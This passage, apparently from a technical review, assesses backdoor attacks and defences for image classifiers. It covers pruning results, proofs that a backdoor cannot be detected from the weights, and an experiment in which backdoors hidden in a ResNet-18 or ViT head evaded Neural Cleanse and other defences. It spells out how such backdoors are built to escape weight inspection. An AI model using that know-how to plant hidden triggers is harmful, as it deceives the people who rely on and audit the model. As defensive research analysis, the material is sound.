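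A low ASR also does not mean that the network works properly again. After feature-map pruning, the network assigned only 6.4% of images with the blended picture to the target class, but it classified just 74.4% of them correctly. Huang and Bu normally used 10% of the training set as clean data, or about 500 images per class on CIFAR-10. Halving that amount left the patch's ASR almost unchanged but lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 86.6%.

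A much broader comparison by Dunnett and colleagues, last revised in January 2025, gives reason for caution about such gains. They ran 122,236 experiments with 16 defences, eight attacks and four architectures, using between 2 and 100 clean images per class. None of the newer pruning methods improved on Fine-Pruning's median results, despite the large improvements claimed for several of them. Fine-Pruning was itself unreliable because the backdoor survived in many cases, even though the median ASR was low. The comparison did not include feature-map pruning, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Huang and Bu's figures.

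Pruning worked better than fine-tuning when clean images were scarce, but a defender without the trigger cannot tell whether it removed the backdoor. In 2026, Reese and colleagues still described complete removal as an unsolved problem.

### What the undetectability proofs cover

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect by any practical inspection of the weights. Cryptographers call a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even with access to all the weights. Black-box undetectability is a weaker property that assumes the inspector can only send inputs and observe outputs.

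Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, build on a white-box proof by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues from 2022. It concerns a network with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and never trained. In a clean network, each unit's weights come from the normal distribution N(0, I). In a backdoored one, they come from

N(0, I + θννᵀ),

where ν is a secret random direction with few nonzero entries and θ sets how much extra variance the weights have along it. Finding the backdoor would mean solving a version of sparse principal component analysis, which researchers believe no efficient algorithm can do. The guarantee is also weaker than cryptographers usually require. An inspector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero, but not fast enough to count as negligible.

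The proof does not support putting a backdoor in the classifier layers, because the altered weights are in the layer that computes the features. It also does not apply to trained networks. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, whose attack changes only fully connected layers, offers a proof for pretrained image classifiers. Eggen and colleagues object that its "clean" model is the original network with random noise added to the weights. This second proof therefore compares the backdoored network with a noisy version that a supplier would not normally release.

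Eggen and colleagues altered a linear layer before the output and merged it into the head, so the released network differs from its clean counterpart only in the head's weights. They conjecture, but do not prove, that no practical test can detect the change. A proof would probably need an exact description of how the weights of trained networks are distributed, which nobody has. The direction they use comes from the boundary between two classes rather than being random, and an inspector could estimate it. Their argument also assumes the inspector has no clean copy of the model and cannot train one.

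The argument for the conjecture is that trained weights already contain strong directions. In a matrix of random weights with variance σ², the eigenvalues of the sample covariance fall between σ²(1 − √γ)² and σ²(1 + √γ)², where γ is the ratio of the matrix's two dimensions. An eigenvalue above that range would be suspicious in a random network, but in a trained one it could just as well come from something the network learned about its images.

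The experiments covered 16 pairs of classes on ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT), using CIFAR-10 and three sets of medical images. Each trigger was meant to make the model classify images of one class as another.

| Network and change of class | ASR on clean network | ASR on backdoored network | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 98% → 98% |
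| ResNet-18, deer to horse | 64% | 90% | 94% → 89% |
| ResNet-18, background to debris (tissue) | 53% | 85% | 93% → 84% |
| ViT, basophil to eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 99% → 99% |
| ViT, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% → 94% |
| ViT, fat to background (tissue) | 96% | 100% | 94% → 94% |

The changed head accounts for most of the attack's success for some pairs, but for others the trigger fools the clean network nearly as often as the backdoored one, so there is little backdoor to detect. Clean accuracy also falls by up to nine points, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract's description of the loss as "negligible".

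Neural Cleanse failed to identify the target class for any of the 16 pairs. Pruning, limiting the size of the weights and adding noise to them often left the attack success rate (ASR) high, but pruning reduced the ASR of one attack on the ViT from 98% to 44%, and limiting the weights reduced that of one attack on ResNet-18 from 88% to 35%.

The defences tested did not include activation clustering, layer-by-layer similarity or the averages of the head's rows. The row averages might well miss this backdoor, because each trigger targets images of only one class. The other two methods examine how the network responds to an image. Eggen and colleagues claim that the backdoor can't be detected from the weights, but they don't claim the same for the trigger, so even if their conjecture is correct, a detector that checks incoming images could still catch the attack.
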